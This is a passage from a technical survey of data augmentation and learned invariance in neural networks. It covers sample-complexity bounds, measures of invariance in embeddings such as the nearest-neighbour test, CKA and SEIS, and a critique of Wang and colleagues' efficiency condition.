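Averaging a model's outputs over transformed copies of the input can make the model invariant even if it has not learned to be. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that, under mild conditions, exact invariance to a finite group takes a number of copies proportional to the size of the group, while approximate invariance takes a number proportional only to the logarithm of that size. In their example with a group of 100 rotations, averaging over five random rotations made a lopsided function look nearly symmetric, but exact symmetry took all 100.

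Their definition of approximate invariance uses the squared change in output, averaged over inputs. In the stricter of their two versions, this average must be small for each transformation separately, but the output may still change a great deal on a few inputs, and those inputs may differ from one transformation to another. A guarantee for every transformation of every input would require adding up the changes over the whole group, which brings back the factor that the logarithm had removed.

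*Data Augmentation* (2026) finds a similar gap for training. Augmenting with a random subset of the group's transformations can match the statistical error of full augmentation, up to a constant, with far fewer transformations than exact invariance needs. Exact invariance can require every transformation in the group if the class of functions is rich enough.

### How many original examples augmentation saves

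So far the number of original examples has been fixed. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) instead ask how many originals a learner needs to get its clean error below $\epsilon$. They assume that augmentation uses *every* transformed copy of each training example, and they count only the originals.

If some classifier in the available class is right on all the data and their transformed versions, the number of examples needed is roughly a dimension divided by $\epsilon$. The dimension depends on the method. Each dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way under the restrictions in the table.

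| Method | Which points and classifiers count |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, in the worst case | Any points, any classifier in the class |
| Augmentation | No two points may be versions of each other |
| Best possible algorithm | As for augmentation, but only classifiers that are constant across the versions of each point |

Suppose a class can label four rotations of each of 1,000 upright images in any way, for 4,000 versions in all. The dimension is then 4,000 for ordinary training and 1,000 for the other two methods. Augmentation needs a quarter as many examples as ordinary training here and is as good as the best algorithm.

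Data augmentation can also be far from the best algorithm. In a version of Shao and colleagues' counterexample, the inputs are the whole numbers from −200 to 200 except zero, and the transformation flips the sign. Every available classifier labels exactly 100 of the positive numbers "1" and everything else "0". The data contain only positive numbers whose correct label is "0". Augmentation has to choose one of these classifiers, so it must label 100 positive numbers "1", and some of those labels will be wrong until it has seen many of the numbers that occur in the data. A better algorithm transforms the test input as well. If the input is 57, its transformed copy is −57, which every classifier labels "0", so by invariance 57 must also be "0". This algorithm needs no training examples. Augmentation can't make this inference because it applies the invariance only to the training data.

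Augmentation can do harm when no available classifier is right on all the transformed data. Shao and colleagues imagine photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, and a transformation that swaps the background. The only two available classifiers use just the background. One labels birds on water "water bird" and birds on land "land bird", and the other does the reverse. A single untransformed photograph is enough to tell which is right on the original data. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so both classifiers are wrong on half the copies, and the learner cannot choose between them.

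In this example, augmentation harms only clean error. The classifier that ordinary training would choose has no clean error, but it misclassifies every bird once the background changes, so its worst-case error is 100%. Both classifiers are equally unreliable across backgrounds, which augmentation correctly reflects, and a class of classifiers that could also take the bird into account would remove the conflict. Most of Shao and colleagues' results on augmentation also require the transformations to form a group, which excludes a range such as rotations of up to 30°.

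In the linear example from Raghunathan and colleagues, adding one correctly labelled copy raises the clean error exactly when the second coordinate's variance is more than three times the first's. Ruling out this harm by covering every direction of the input space takes at least 3,072 originals and copies in total for a linear model on CIFAR-10 images.

### Estimating the average

Even the average loss, which random augmentation targets directly, takes many copies to estimate. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, measured how many by working out the exact average for a linear model with squared loss. If $T(x)$ is a randomly transformed image, $W$ the weights and $b$ a constant, then

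$$\mathbb E\,\|y-W\,T(x)-b\|^2=\|y-W\,\mathbb E[T(x)]-b\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W\,\mathrm{Cov}[T(x)]\,W^\top\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the average image, which for random shifts is a blurred version of the original. The second is a penalty on weights that respond to the transformation. Because the researchers knew both terms exactly, they could check how quickly estimates from random copies approach the true value.

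Estimating the loss correctly for a single 64 × 64 pixel image under random shifts took between 1,000 and 10,000 shifted copies. Copies of different images can partly substitute for one another, so a full data set needs fewer per image. A linear model on MNIST needed at least 50 copies per image even with thousands of images, and 50 were not enough with a small training set. If a training program draws one new copy of each image per pass, 50 copies take 50 passes. A deep network might need more or fewer, since the exact formula holds only for linear models.

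Bouyahia and colleagues bound the expected gap between a model's error on new, untransformed data and its average error on the augmented training set. With $m$ original examples, $n$ random transformations applied to each, a finite set $\mathcal W$ of possible models and a finite set $\mathcal A$ of transformations, their bound for error rates is

$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\mathcal W|}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\mathcal A|}{n}}\right).$$

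$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the augmented and original distributions, and measures how far augmentation has moved the data. More originals reduce the middle term and more copies reduce the last one, but neither reduces $D$. $D$ is zero if the test data go through the same random transformations as the training data.

The last term grows only with the logarithm of the number of transformations, which helps with large sets. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 69,000 draws per image from a set of a million transformations. For a set of 775, it takes about 33,000 draws, many times the size of the set. Bouyahia and colleagues point out that the term disappears when the program applies every transformation once, so by this measure random sampling makes little sense for small sets.

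A bound on the average is also a weak basis for a claim about the worst case. A worst-case guarantee of 1% on the grid of 775 transformations requires a bound on the average of 0.0013%. Getting the last term of the formula alone down to that level would take about 20 billion random draws per image.

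## Measuring invariance in a model's embeddings

A guarantee requires fewer copies when a model's outputs change slowly between them, so it is useful to measure how far rotation moves the embeddings. As before, though, rescaling the embeddings changes every distance without changing a prediction. The distance between the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy therefore means little until it is compared with another distance, and researchers have used different distances for this comparison.

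### The largest distance between two transformations

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, introduced a measure of invariance and a nearest-neighbour test to use in its place. Wang and colleagues kept both in their 2022 paper and used the test to compare more training methods. For the measure, let $Q_a$ be the cloud of a model's outputs on the test images after transformation $a$. The measure is the largest distance between any two of these clouds:

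$$I=\sup_{a_1,a_2\in\mathcal A}W_1\big(Q_{a_1},Q_{a_2}\big).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, and a value of 0 means perfect invariance. A made-up example has two cats, three rotations and a model that outputs a single number.

| | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Cat B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The clouds for 0° and 60° are the farthest apart. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs each cat with itself, at distances of 0.5 and 0.6, so $I=0.55$. If all six numbers were ten times as large, $I$ would be 5.5. Wang and colleagues found this lack of an upper limit inconvenient and replaced $I$ with a score between 0 and 1. $I$ also uses the worst pair of transformations but averages over images, so it can be small even when a few images move a long way.

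### The nearest-neighbour test

With $t$ transformations, the test has four steps.

1. Take all test images of one class and make all $t$ versions of each.
2. For each image, find the $t$ versions whose outputs are closest to its own, among all versions of all images in the class. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two output vectors.
3. Compute the share of these neighbours that are versions of the image itself.
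4. Average this share over the images in the class, and then over the classes.

The three nearest neighbours of cat A at 0° are its own three versions, which gives a score of 3/3. For cat B at 0°, the first two are its own versions at 0° and 30°. The third is cat A at 60°, which is 0.5 away, while cat B's own 60° version is 0.6 away. Cat B therefore scores 2/3, and the class scores 83%. Multiplying all the outputs by ten does not change this score.

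The lowest possible score is 20% for five transformations and 16.7% for six, since each image is its own nearest neighbour. Choosing the other neighbours at random would hardly raise the score, to an expected 20.06% in a class of 1,000 images with five versions each.

### Results on digits and photographs

Wang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested three sets of transformations: removing increasing amounts of fine detail ("texture"), rotating by up to 60°, and changing contrast, including a switch to negative colours. They trained each augmented network on only the originals and one altered version of each image, but tested it on all five or six versions. They trained every network from three random starting points. They compared six alignment penalties, trying eight weights for each and reporting the one with the highest worst-case accuracy.

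The table gives worst-case accuracy first and the invariance score second, both in per cent. Plain augmentation uses no penalty. The squared-distance and cosine penalties compare the logits of an image with those of its own copy. The last penalty uses a discriminator, a small classifier trained to tell the originals' logits from the copies', while the main network learns to make the two indistinguishable.

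| Data and transformation | No augmentation | Plain augmentation | Squared distance | Cosine | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 98.3 / 92.4 | 99.0 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 100 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 35.0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 28.9 / 20.6 | 93.6 / 58.3 | 95.1 / 65.4 | 93.5 / 29.1 | 93.2 / 39.3 |
| MNIST, contrast | 26.0 / 20.7 | 95.4 / 37.5 | 97.4 / 41.3 | 97.9 / 26.3 | 97.7 / 20.0 |
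| CIFAR-10, texture | 38.3 / 44.7 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 79.4 / 100 | 76.8 / 94.2 | 77.3 / 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 15.3 / 47.3 | 49.0 / 54.6 | 51.1 / 55.2 | 47.0 / 55.7 | 47.7 / 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 54.5 / 53.1 | 77.7 / 67.5 | 83.4 / 71.3 | 80.7 / 53.6 | 80.8 / 66.6 |

On rotated digits, plain augmentation and the cosine penalty reached almost the same worst-case accuracy, but one had twice the invariance score of the other. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the scores varied by only about 2 points and 0.6 points between training runs. For contrast changes on MNIST, the networks trained with the cosine and discriminator penalties had the highest worst-case accuracy of all the augmented networks but the lowest invariance scores.

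The CIFAR-10 rotation results also show that worst-case accuracy and the invariance score are only loosely connected. Plain augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 34 points and the invariance score by 7. A penalty on the sum of absolute differences, which the table omits, gave a worst-case accuracy of 50.7% and an invariance score of 40.7, lower than the score without augmentation.

Accuracy and invariance can also rise together. In the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues trained one network on whichever of the five rotations currently had the highest loss, and added the squared-distance penalty. Worst-case accuracy on MNIST was 98.8% with the penalty and 94.0% without it, and the invariance score was 92.9 with it and 64.3 without. This comparison favours invariance more than the later tables do, partly because the network had trained on every angle in the test.

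A larger weight on each penalty might have given more invariance but lower accuracy, so the scores in the table are not necessarily the highest each penalty can reach. The averages also come from only three runs. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged only 68.7% on MNIST textures, with a standard deviation of 41 points, which is about what one would get if two runs succeeded and the third did no better than guessing.

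### When the score is misleading

A model can score low even when rotation hardly moves its outputs. Suppose the outputs for all cats lie within 0.001 of one another, and rotation shifts each by a similar amount in an unpredictable direction. A cat's nearest neighbours are then more or less random, and the score is close to 20%. In a second model, the outputs for different cats lie 10 units apart and rotation moves each by up to 4. Every cat stays closest to its own rotated versions, so the score is 100%, although the outputs move thousands of times as far as in the first model.

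Good classifiers may well behave like the first model. Both papers' formulas use the vector of softmax probabilities as the model's output, and a confident network gives nearly every cat image a probability close to 1 for "cat" and close to 0 for everything else. That might explain why networks with over 90% worst-case accuracy on MNIST have such low invariance scores, but checking this would require the distances themselves. It would also fit the results for the two networks trained without augmentation. Under rotation, the CIFAR-10 network had the lower worst-case accuracy, 15.3% against 28.9%, but the higher invariance score, 47.3 against 20.6.

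The measure $I$ and the test can even give opposite results for the same model. Wang and colleagues warn that too large a penalty pushes a network towards giving every input the same embedding. A network that did this would be perfectly invariant by the measure. But all distances in the test would be tied, so its score would be near the minimum unless the program broke ties in favour of an image's own versions.

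A high score can also be misleading because the test only compares images within one class. A rotated dog image can end up among the cats without lowering the score, as long as it is still closer to its original than the other dog images are. That is why the CIFAR-10 texture network described earlier could score 100 despite its errors.

In layers before the logits, one can change the score at will without affecting any prediction. Sevetlidis's construction makes this possible by adding a coordinate that the rest of the network ignores. If the coordinate is a large multiple of the rotation angle, an upright cat's nearest neighbours are the other upright cats, and the score falls to about 20%. If it is a large number that is different for each photograph but the same at every angle, the score rises to 100%. Sevetlidis concludes that one has to measure the embedding itself or build invariance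 into the model or its training.

### Distances relative to other images

Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, divide the distance between an image and its copy by the average distance to other images. At each layer, they compute

$$\sigma(x)=1-\frac{d(x,a(x))}{\frac1N\sum_{j}d(x,x_j)},$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between two embeddings and the $x_j$ are the $N$ test images. A score of 1 means that the copy has the same embedding as the original, and 0 means that it is as far away as an average image.

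When the cats' embeddings are all within 0.001 of one another, this score is correctly close to 1, because the average in its denominator also includes dogs and ships and so stays large.

Hernández-García and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with random geometric changes and changes in brightness and contrast. They computed the invariance score on all 10,000 test images with five random transformations. Although the network had trained on such changes, its embeddings were no more invariant than the raw pixels at any layer. They trained a second network with a penalty on differences between copies of the same image, and its embeddings became more invariant from layer to layer, except at the last one. Accuracy was almost the same, 91.5% without the penalty and 92.2% with it. The experiment did not measure worst-case error.

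### Embeddings that change in a regular way

An embedding can also change predictably with the angle. A model is *equivariant* if transforming the input changes the embedding in a fixed way that depends only on the transformation. For example, rotating a photograph by 90° may rotate a grid of features by 90° without otherwise changing it. Invariance is the special case in which the embedding stays the same.

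Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure the departure from equivariance. For the invariance of an embedding, their formula is

$$E=\frac{1}{M\,n\,|G|}\sum_{x}\sum_{a\in G}m\big(e(a(x)),\,\bar e(x)\big).$$

$G$ is a group of transformations, here the eight rotations by multiples of 45°, and $n$ is the number of images. $\bar e(x)$ is the average embedding of all eight versions of an image $x$, $m$ is a distance, and $M$ is the average distance between different images. Lower values mean more invariance.

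Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained on random rotations with networks that have rotation equivariance built into their layers. Both kinds classified rotated digits with over 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks had lower invariance error when it was measured by Euclidean distance, but the ordinary networks had lower error when it was measured by cosine similarity. Without the division by $M$, the equivariant networks had lower error by cosine similarity too. The ordinary networks showed no sign of becoming more equivariant layer by layer during training, and their invariance appeared only near the end of the network.

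Kvinge and colleagues also measured invariance on kinds of images the networks had never seen. The embeddings of the augmented networks were still far more invariant than those of untrained networks, so some of the learned invariance carried over, though Kvinge and colleagues call this generalisation mild. When invariance was measured on softmax probabilities instead, the untrained networks were the most invariant, because an untrained network gives nearly the same output for any input. This is another reason an invariance score needs a comparison with different images.

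Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, show the same problem in an older measure called local equivariance error. It estimates how strongly the output reacts to a tiny rotation relative to the size of the output, and it needs an assumption about how the output ought to change. They propose a test that needs no such assumption, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $\tilde K$ be the table of inner products between the embeddings of all pairs of images, after subtracting the average embedding, and $\tilde K_a$ the same table for the transformed images. Then

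$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle\tilde K,\tilde K_a\rangle}{\|\tilde K\|\,\|\tilde K_a\|}.$$

It equals 1 when the pattern of similarities between images is the same before and after the transformation, apart from scale. Schlesinger and colleagues compared the two measures on networks that process rotated point clouds. In both columns, a lower value is supposed to mean more equivariance.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
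|---|---|---|
| Equivariance built in | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The older measure ranks the provably equivariant network last and the untrained one first, while CKA puts them in the right order. Across several image and physics tasks, with ten training runs each, augmentation raised CKA at the last layer in most cases, though not for colouring black-and-white pictures.

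CKA cannot replace a measure of invariance, however. If rotating the photographs rotated all their embeddings together about their centre, every embedding might move a long way, but CKA would still be 1. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that CKA barely reflects the damage interpolation does when an image is rotated by an angle other than a multiple of 90°.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) reports equivariance and invariance separately. The equivariance score measures how well a linear map can relate the features before and after a transformation, and the invariance score shows whether the features also keep their arrangement. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, augmentation with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale raised the invariance score at the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45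 to 0.62.

This is compatible with the result from Hernández-García and colleagues, who compared the layers of a network trained with augmentation to the input pixels, while Lin and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation. Schlesinger and colleagues object that the SEIS equivariance score drops even for networks that are exactly equivariant, if a rotation mixes their feature channels as well as positions. This objection is weaker for a ResNet-18, which has no such structure built in.

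### Large pretrained encoders

Many applications take their embeddings from a large *encoder*, a network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. One of the most common is DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) tests how well a linear map can predict DINOv2's embedding of a transformed image from its embedding of the original, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average.

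| Transformation | Any linear map | Only rotations and reflections of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 10 pixels | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Rotation in the image plane by 30° | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rotation in the image plane by 90° | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Turn about the vertical axis by 90° | 0.27 | −0.25 |

An invariant embedding would score 1 in both columns, because the identity map would be perfect. DINOv2 scores far below 1 even for a 30° turn. In the last row, the object turns in depth, which reveals some parts and hides others, so a low value there is less surprising.

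*What DINO saw* (2026) shows how much this can reduce accuracy in practice. A linear classifier used DINOv2's features to mark which object each part of a photograph belongs to. The test transformed each photograph and then applied the inverse transformation to its features, so a perfectly equivariant encoder would have lost no accuracy. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.76 for both unchanged and cyclically shifted photographs, but 0.48 for upside-down photographs and 0.46 for those rotated a quarter turn.

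Microscope images of tissue have no natural upright position, so invariance to rotation matters more for them. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) rotates such images in steps of 15° and checks whether each image keeps the same nearest neighbours when all images turn together. An encoder would pass this check perfectly even if rotation shifted every embedding by the same amount. This is one reason to also measure the cosine distance between original and rotated embeddings, as the paper does.

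*Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) instead divides the distance between an image and its copy by the average distance to a random image, much as Hernández-García and colleagues do. Colour changes moved the pathology encoders' embeddings more than flips and crops did. On average, all the transformations moved the embeddings less than replacing the image with a random one did. But the spread of distances to random images was about as large as their average, so a copy with a typical normalised distance may still be farther from the original than some unrelated images are.

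Other evaluations compare images without pairing them. For example, *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) compares the average embedding of simulated scenes with that of real ones. These averages can coincide even when no simulated scene's embedding is close to that of its real counterpart.

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that whether an encoder should be invariant depends on its use. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests vision-language models on both recognising that two pictures show the same thing and identifying the transformation between them. If the encoder has discarded the angle of a rotation, the rest of the model cannot recover it.

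### Whether invariant embeddings make a network robust

None of these measurements shows that a network is robust because its embeddings are invariant. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation directly in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*. If an embedding is invariant, a network that recognises a person's upright face will also recognise it upside down, even if the only upside-down faces it saw in training were other people's. They therefore trained networks on faces and on ImageNet photographs, transformed images from only some of the categories during training, and tested accuracy on transformed images from the others.

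They also measured invariance in individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's embedding. If $f_k(x)$ is the output of neuron $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its invariance for an image is

$$h_k(x)=1-\frac{|f_k(a(x))-f_k(x)|}{f_k(a(x))+f_k(x)}.$$

An output that drops from 0.8 to 0.6 gives an invariance score of 0.86. A neuron that responds to neither version of an image is trivially invariant and contributes nothing to the model's answer, so the average includes only images to which the neuron responds. To check that the excluded responses had little effect on accuracy, Jang and colleagues switched off the 80% to 90% of neurons that did not respond to a given image, and accuracy fell by less than 1% overall.

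When only a few categories had appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories very well, even though they had almost no invariance. They seemed to use the transformation as a clue to the category. If only a handful of people ever appear upside down, an upside-down face probably belongs to one of them. As more categories appeared transformed, invariance rose, and so did accuracy on transformed images from the remaining categories. Invariance did not predict accuracy on the categories that had appeared transformed in training.

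Jang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that invariance drives robustness once enough categories appear transformed in training. The evidence is a correlation, since invariance and robustness both rose with the number of transformed categories and nobody changed invariance on its own. But invariance was almost equally high for categories with and without transformed training images, as one would expect if the network had learned something general about the transformation. Invariance rose about twice as much for local changes such as blurring as for geometric ones such as rotation. Their work left open how networks become robust to rotation without invariant embeddings.

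## The efficiency condition: each transformed sample stays closest to its original

The distributional distance can be zero although the paired distance is large, as in the earlier example of two images that swap embeddings. Wang and colleagues exclude this with an assumption they call *efficiency*: the embedding of a transformed image must be at least as close to that of its own original as to that of any other image in the data. For every transformation $a$ in the set, every image $x$ and every other image $x'$,

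$$\|e(a(x))-e(x)\|_1\;\le\;\|e(a(x))-e(x')\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

The name comes from the intuition that if rotating photograph A produces something closer to photograph B than to A, a smaller change to B would have been a simpler way to make the same picture. But the inequality compares embeddings, which depend on the network as well as the picture, so the same 60° rotation can satisfy the condition in one network and violate it in another. In the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition therefore restricts the model as much as the transformations.

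The condition alone does not make a network robust. A network that gives every image the same embedding satisfies it, because all the distances are zero. A less trivial network can also satisfy it and still make mistakes. Suppose a network classifies images with positive embeddings as cats and those with negative embeddings as dogs. It gives a cat image the embedding 1 and a dog image −10. Rotating the images changes the cat's embedding to −4 and leaves the dog's at −10. The rotated cat is 5 from the original cat and 6 from the dog, so the condition holds, but the network now classifies the cat as a dog.

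### Why the two distances coincide

Let $c_{ij}=\|e(x_i)-e(a(x_j))\|_1$ be the distance from original $i$ to copy $j$, and arrange these distances in a table with one row per original and one column per copy. A matching picks one entry from each row and each column. Pairing every image with its own copy picks the diagonal. The efficiency condition means that each diagonal entry is the smallest in its column, so for any matching $\pi$,

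$$\sum_i c_{i\,\pi(i)}\;\ge\;\sum_i c_{\pi(i)\,\pi(i)}\;=\;\sum_j c_{jj}.$$

The last step holds because $\pi(i)$ runs through every copy exactly once. No matching gives a smaller distance than the diagonal one, so the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the paired distance.

The general definition of the Wasserstein distance also allows a plan to split a point and send the parts to different places. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves that splitting never lowers the minimum cost between two clouds of $n$ equally weighted points. This is because the possible plans form a many-sided solid whose corners are the one-to-one matchings, and the cost is linear, so it always reaches its minimum at a corner.

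Wang and colleagues state that the Wasserstein distance equals the sum of the paired distances. When each point has weight $1/n$, as in *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), it equals their average. The sum is correct if each cloud has a total mass of $n$, as in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026). For 1,000 images, the sum is 1,000 times the average, which matters when adding the distance to an error rate between 0 and 1.

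The assumption uses the smallest entry in each column (each copy is closest to its own original), but the published proof uses the smallest entry in each row (each original is closest to its own copy). Either condition is enough, but neither implies the other. For example, take originals at 0 and 10, with copies at −6 and 5.5. Each copy is closest to its own original, but the original at 0 is closer to the other image's copy (5.5 away) than to its own (6 away). The column condition is more useful for worst-case error because the argument still works when each image has a different rotation, as happens when one searches for each image's worst rotation separately.

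### When images of different classes trade places

Suppose we have 50 photographs of cats in front of horizontal blinds and 50 of dogs in front of a fence with vertical slats. A network has learned to use only the stripes. Its embedding is +1 for horizontal stripes and −1 for vertical ones, and it classifies a photograph as "cat" when the embedding is positive. Rotating the photographs by 90 degrees makes the blinds vertical and the fence slats horizontal.

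| Images | Embedding at 0° | Embedding at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cats | +1 | −1 |
| 50 dogs | −1 | +1 |

At both angles, the cloud has 50 points at +1 and 50 at −1, so the distributional distance is zero. By Wang and colleagues' measure $I$, this network is perfectly invariant to the two rotations. Its clean error is zero, but its worst-case error is 100% because it misclassifies every image after rotation. The paired distance of 2 reveals the problem. The efficiency condition fails for all 100 images, since each rotated copy has the same embedding as the originals of the other class.

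The distributional distance is zero only because the classes are the same size. With 60 cats and 40 dogs it would be 0.4, still far below the paired distance of 2, and the worst-case error would still be 100%. So clean error plus distributional distance cannot be a general upper bound on worst-case error, which limits the error bounds available in the next section.

Computing the distributional distance separately for each class would expose the swap between cats and dogs, since each class moves by 2. But it would miss swaps within a class, which can also be harmful. Suppose a network misclassifies one of ten cats at each of ten angles, a different cat each time. At every angle, nine embeddings are at +1 and one is at −1. The cloud for the class is therefore the same at every angle, which keeps the error rate at 10%, but every cat is misclassified at some angle, so the worst-case error is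 100%.

### The check on handwritten digits

In the 2020 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested the condition by rotating each of 1,000 MNIST training digits by 60°. They checked whether each digit was closer to its own rotated copy than to any other digit's copy, which is the row version of the condition that their proof uses. They did this for a plain network, a network trained with augmentation, and one trained on the worst rotation of each digit with an alignment penalty.

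In a harder variant, half of the digits were the other half rotated by 15°, so every digit had a near-duplicate. The table also shows how far the paired distance exceeded an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

| | Plain | Augmented | Worst-case training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 0.5% | 15.2% | 99.9% |
| Paired distance ÷ estimated Wasserstein distance | 1.43 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
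| Harder variant: condition holds | 0.1% | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Harder variant: paired ÷ estimated Wasserstein | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.02 |

Picking one of the 1,000 copies at random would find the right one 0.1% of the time. The plain network found it five times as often in the first test and no more often than chance in the harder one.

The middle column shows that a network can be robust without satisfying the condition. In the main experiments, the same kind of augmentation gave a worst-case accuracy of 93.6% on rotated test digits, but in this column the condition held for only about one digit in seven. If a transformed 7 is closer to another 7 than to its original, it violates the condition, but this doesn't cause a wrong answer.

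Wang and colleagues considered the exact Wasserstein distance too hard to compute, so they matched greedily, pairing each digit with the nearest copy still available. A greedy matching can give a larger distance than the optimal matching but never a smaller one, so the ratios in the table are lower limits and the true ratios may be higher. An exact calculation was feasible, since standard algorithms find the optimal matching of 1,000 points in seconds.

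Judging by angle alone, the condition should fail for only half of the digits in the harder variant, not for all of them as Wang and colleagues expected. An upright digit is 60° from its own copy and 75° from its tilted twin's copy, so its own copy is closer. The tilted twin is also 60° from its own copy but only 45° from the upright digit's copy. (If the twins lean the other way, the two halves change roles.) The condition held for 71.1% of digits, so at least 21% of all digits kept their own copy closest even though another was closer in angle, and for those digits the penalty did more than preserve the order of the angles.

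The check covers only one rotation, although the condition must hold for all of them, and it uses training digits, to which the penalty had already been applied. The distances are also too large to come from the softmax probabilities in the formal assumption. Two probability vectors differ by at most 2 in this measure, so 1,000 pairs can total at most 2,000, but the reported paired distance for the plain network is 217,968. The distances must therefore come from the logits or another layer, and the result may not hold for the probabilities. The 2022 version keeps the assumption but omits the check.

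### Circularity

Wang and colleagues concede that the condition does not hold in general, but say it holds for the training method that relies on it. This is to be expected, because the penalty pulls each copy towards its original while the classification loss keeps different digits apart.

The argument is circular as a justification for the penalty. Wang and colleagues want to reduce the Wasserstein distance, and they use the proposition to argue that the paired distance, which is much easier to compute, can replace it. But the two distances are equal only after the penalty has made the efficiency condition hold. When training starts, the condition may fail for nearly every image.

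The penalty does not need this justification, however. The paired distance is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance, so making the paired distance small also makes the Wasserstein distance small. The condition is needed only to infer a small paired distance from a small Wasserstein distance. Testing the condition requires knowing which copy belongs to which original, and anyone who knows that can compute the paired distance directly.

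The proposition would save work if the pairs were unknown, for example when comparing simulated scenes with unrelated photographs of real scenes. But then nobody could check the condition, and a swap between classes would go unnoticed.

### Dense data and near-duplicates

Whether the condition holds also depends on the number of images. With a single image it always holds, but each added image could be closer to a transformed copy than the copy's own original is. If $n$ points spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$. Going from 1,000 digits to the full 60,000 in the MNIST training set would shorten this distance by a third in ten dimensions, and by a factor of almost eight if the embeddings lie close to a two-dimensional surface. The 99.9% in the table is for 1,000 digits, so the figure for the full set would probably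 be lower.

In the extreme case, the data already contain the rotated picture. Then one can set $x'=a(x)$, which makes the right side of the inequality zero. The left side must also be zero, so the condition holds only if the rotation leaves the embedding unchanged. If the data include every picture at every tilt, the efficiency condition amounts to exact embedding invariance, which is too strong to assume.

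Near-duplicates do little damage to the conclusion, though. Every matching uses one entry from each column of the distance table, so it costs at least as much as the column minima together. This gives

$$0\;\le\;D_{\text{pair}}-W_1\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_j\Big(c_{jj}-\min_i c_{ij}\Big).$$

If no copy is more than $\tau$ farther from its own original than from the nearest other original, the two distances differ by at most $\tau$. Two nearly identical photographs may swap places in the embedding and violate the condition, but the resulting difference is as small as the distance between them. Reporting the average on the right would be more informative than reporting the share of images that pass a yes-or-no test.

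The condition is also stronger than the result requires. If a rotation shifts all embeddings by the same vector $v$, the paired and distributional distances both equal the length of $v$, no matter how many rotated samples end up closer to another sample's original than to their own. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which the average distance under any matching is at least the length of $v$.

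### Concentration in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning raises a similar question about averages and individual images. It trains an *encoder*, the part of a network that computes embeddings, without labels. Training pulls together the embeddings of two random augmented versions of each image and keeps the embeddings of different images apart. A simple classifier trained on these embeddings often works well, so training must have brought the embeddings of images in the same class closer together, as well as those of versions of the same image.

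Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, explain this by the versions that different images share. Two photographs of dogs may have little in common, but a crop of each may show just a dog's head. They define the *augmented distance* between two images as the smallest distance between any version of one and any version of the other:

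$$d_{\mathcal A}(x_1,x_2)=\min_{a,a'\in\mathcal A}\|a(x_1)-a'(x_2)\|.$$

An augmentation set is *$(\sigma,\delta)$-concentrated* if each class has a main part that contains at least a share $\sigma$ of its images, and any two images in that part have an augmented distance of at most $\delta$. Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the share of images with two versions whose embeddings are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. If the centres of the classes are far enough from one another in the embedding, a classifier that picks the nearest centre has

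$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;(1-\sigma)+R_\varepsilon.$$

The proof connects the embeddings of any two images in the main part in three steps. The first image's embedding is within $\varepsilon$ of the embedding of its shared version. That embedding is close to the embedding of the second image's matching version, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the embeddings of the second image's other versions. The same steps work when they start from a transformed version of the first image, so the same expression also bounds worst-case error over the augmentation set, although Huang and colleagues state it only for untransformed images.

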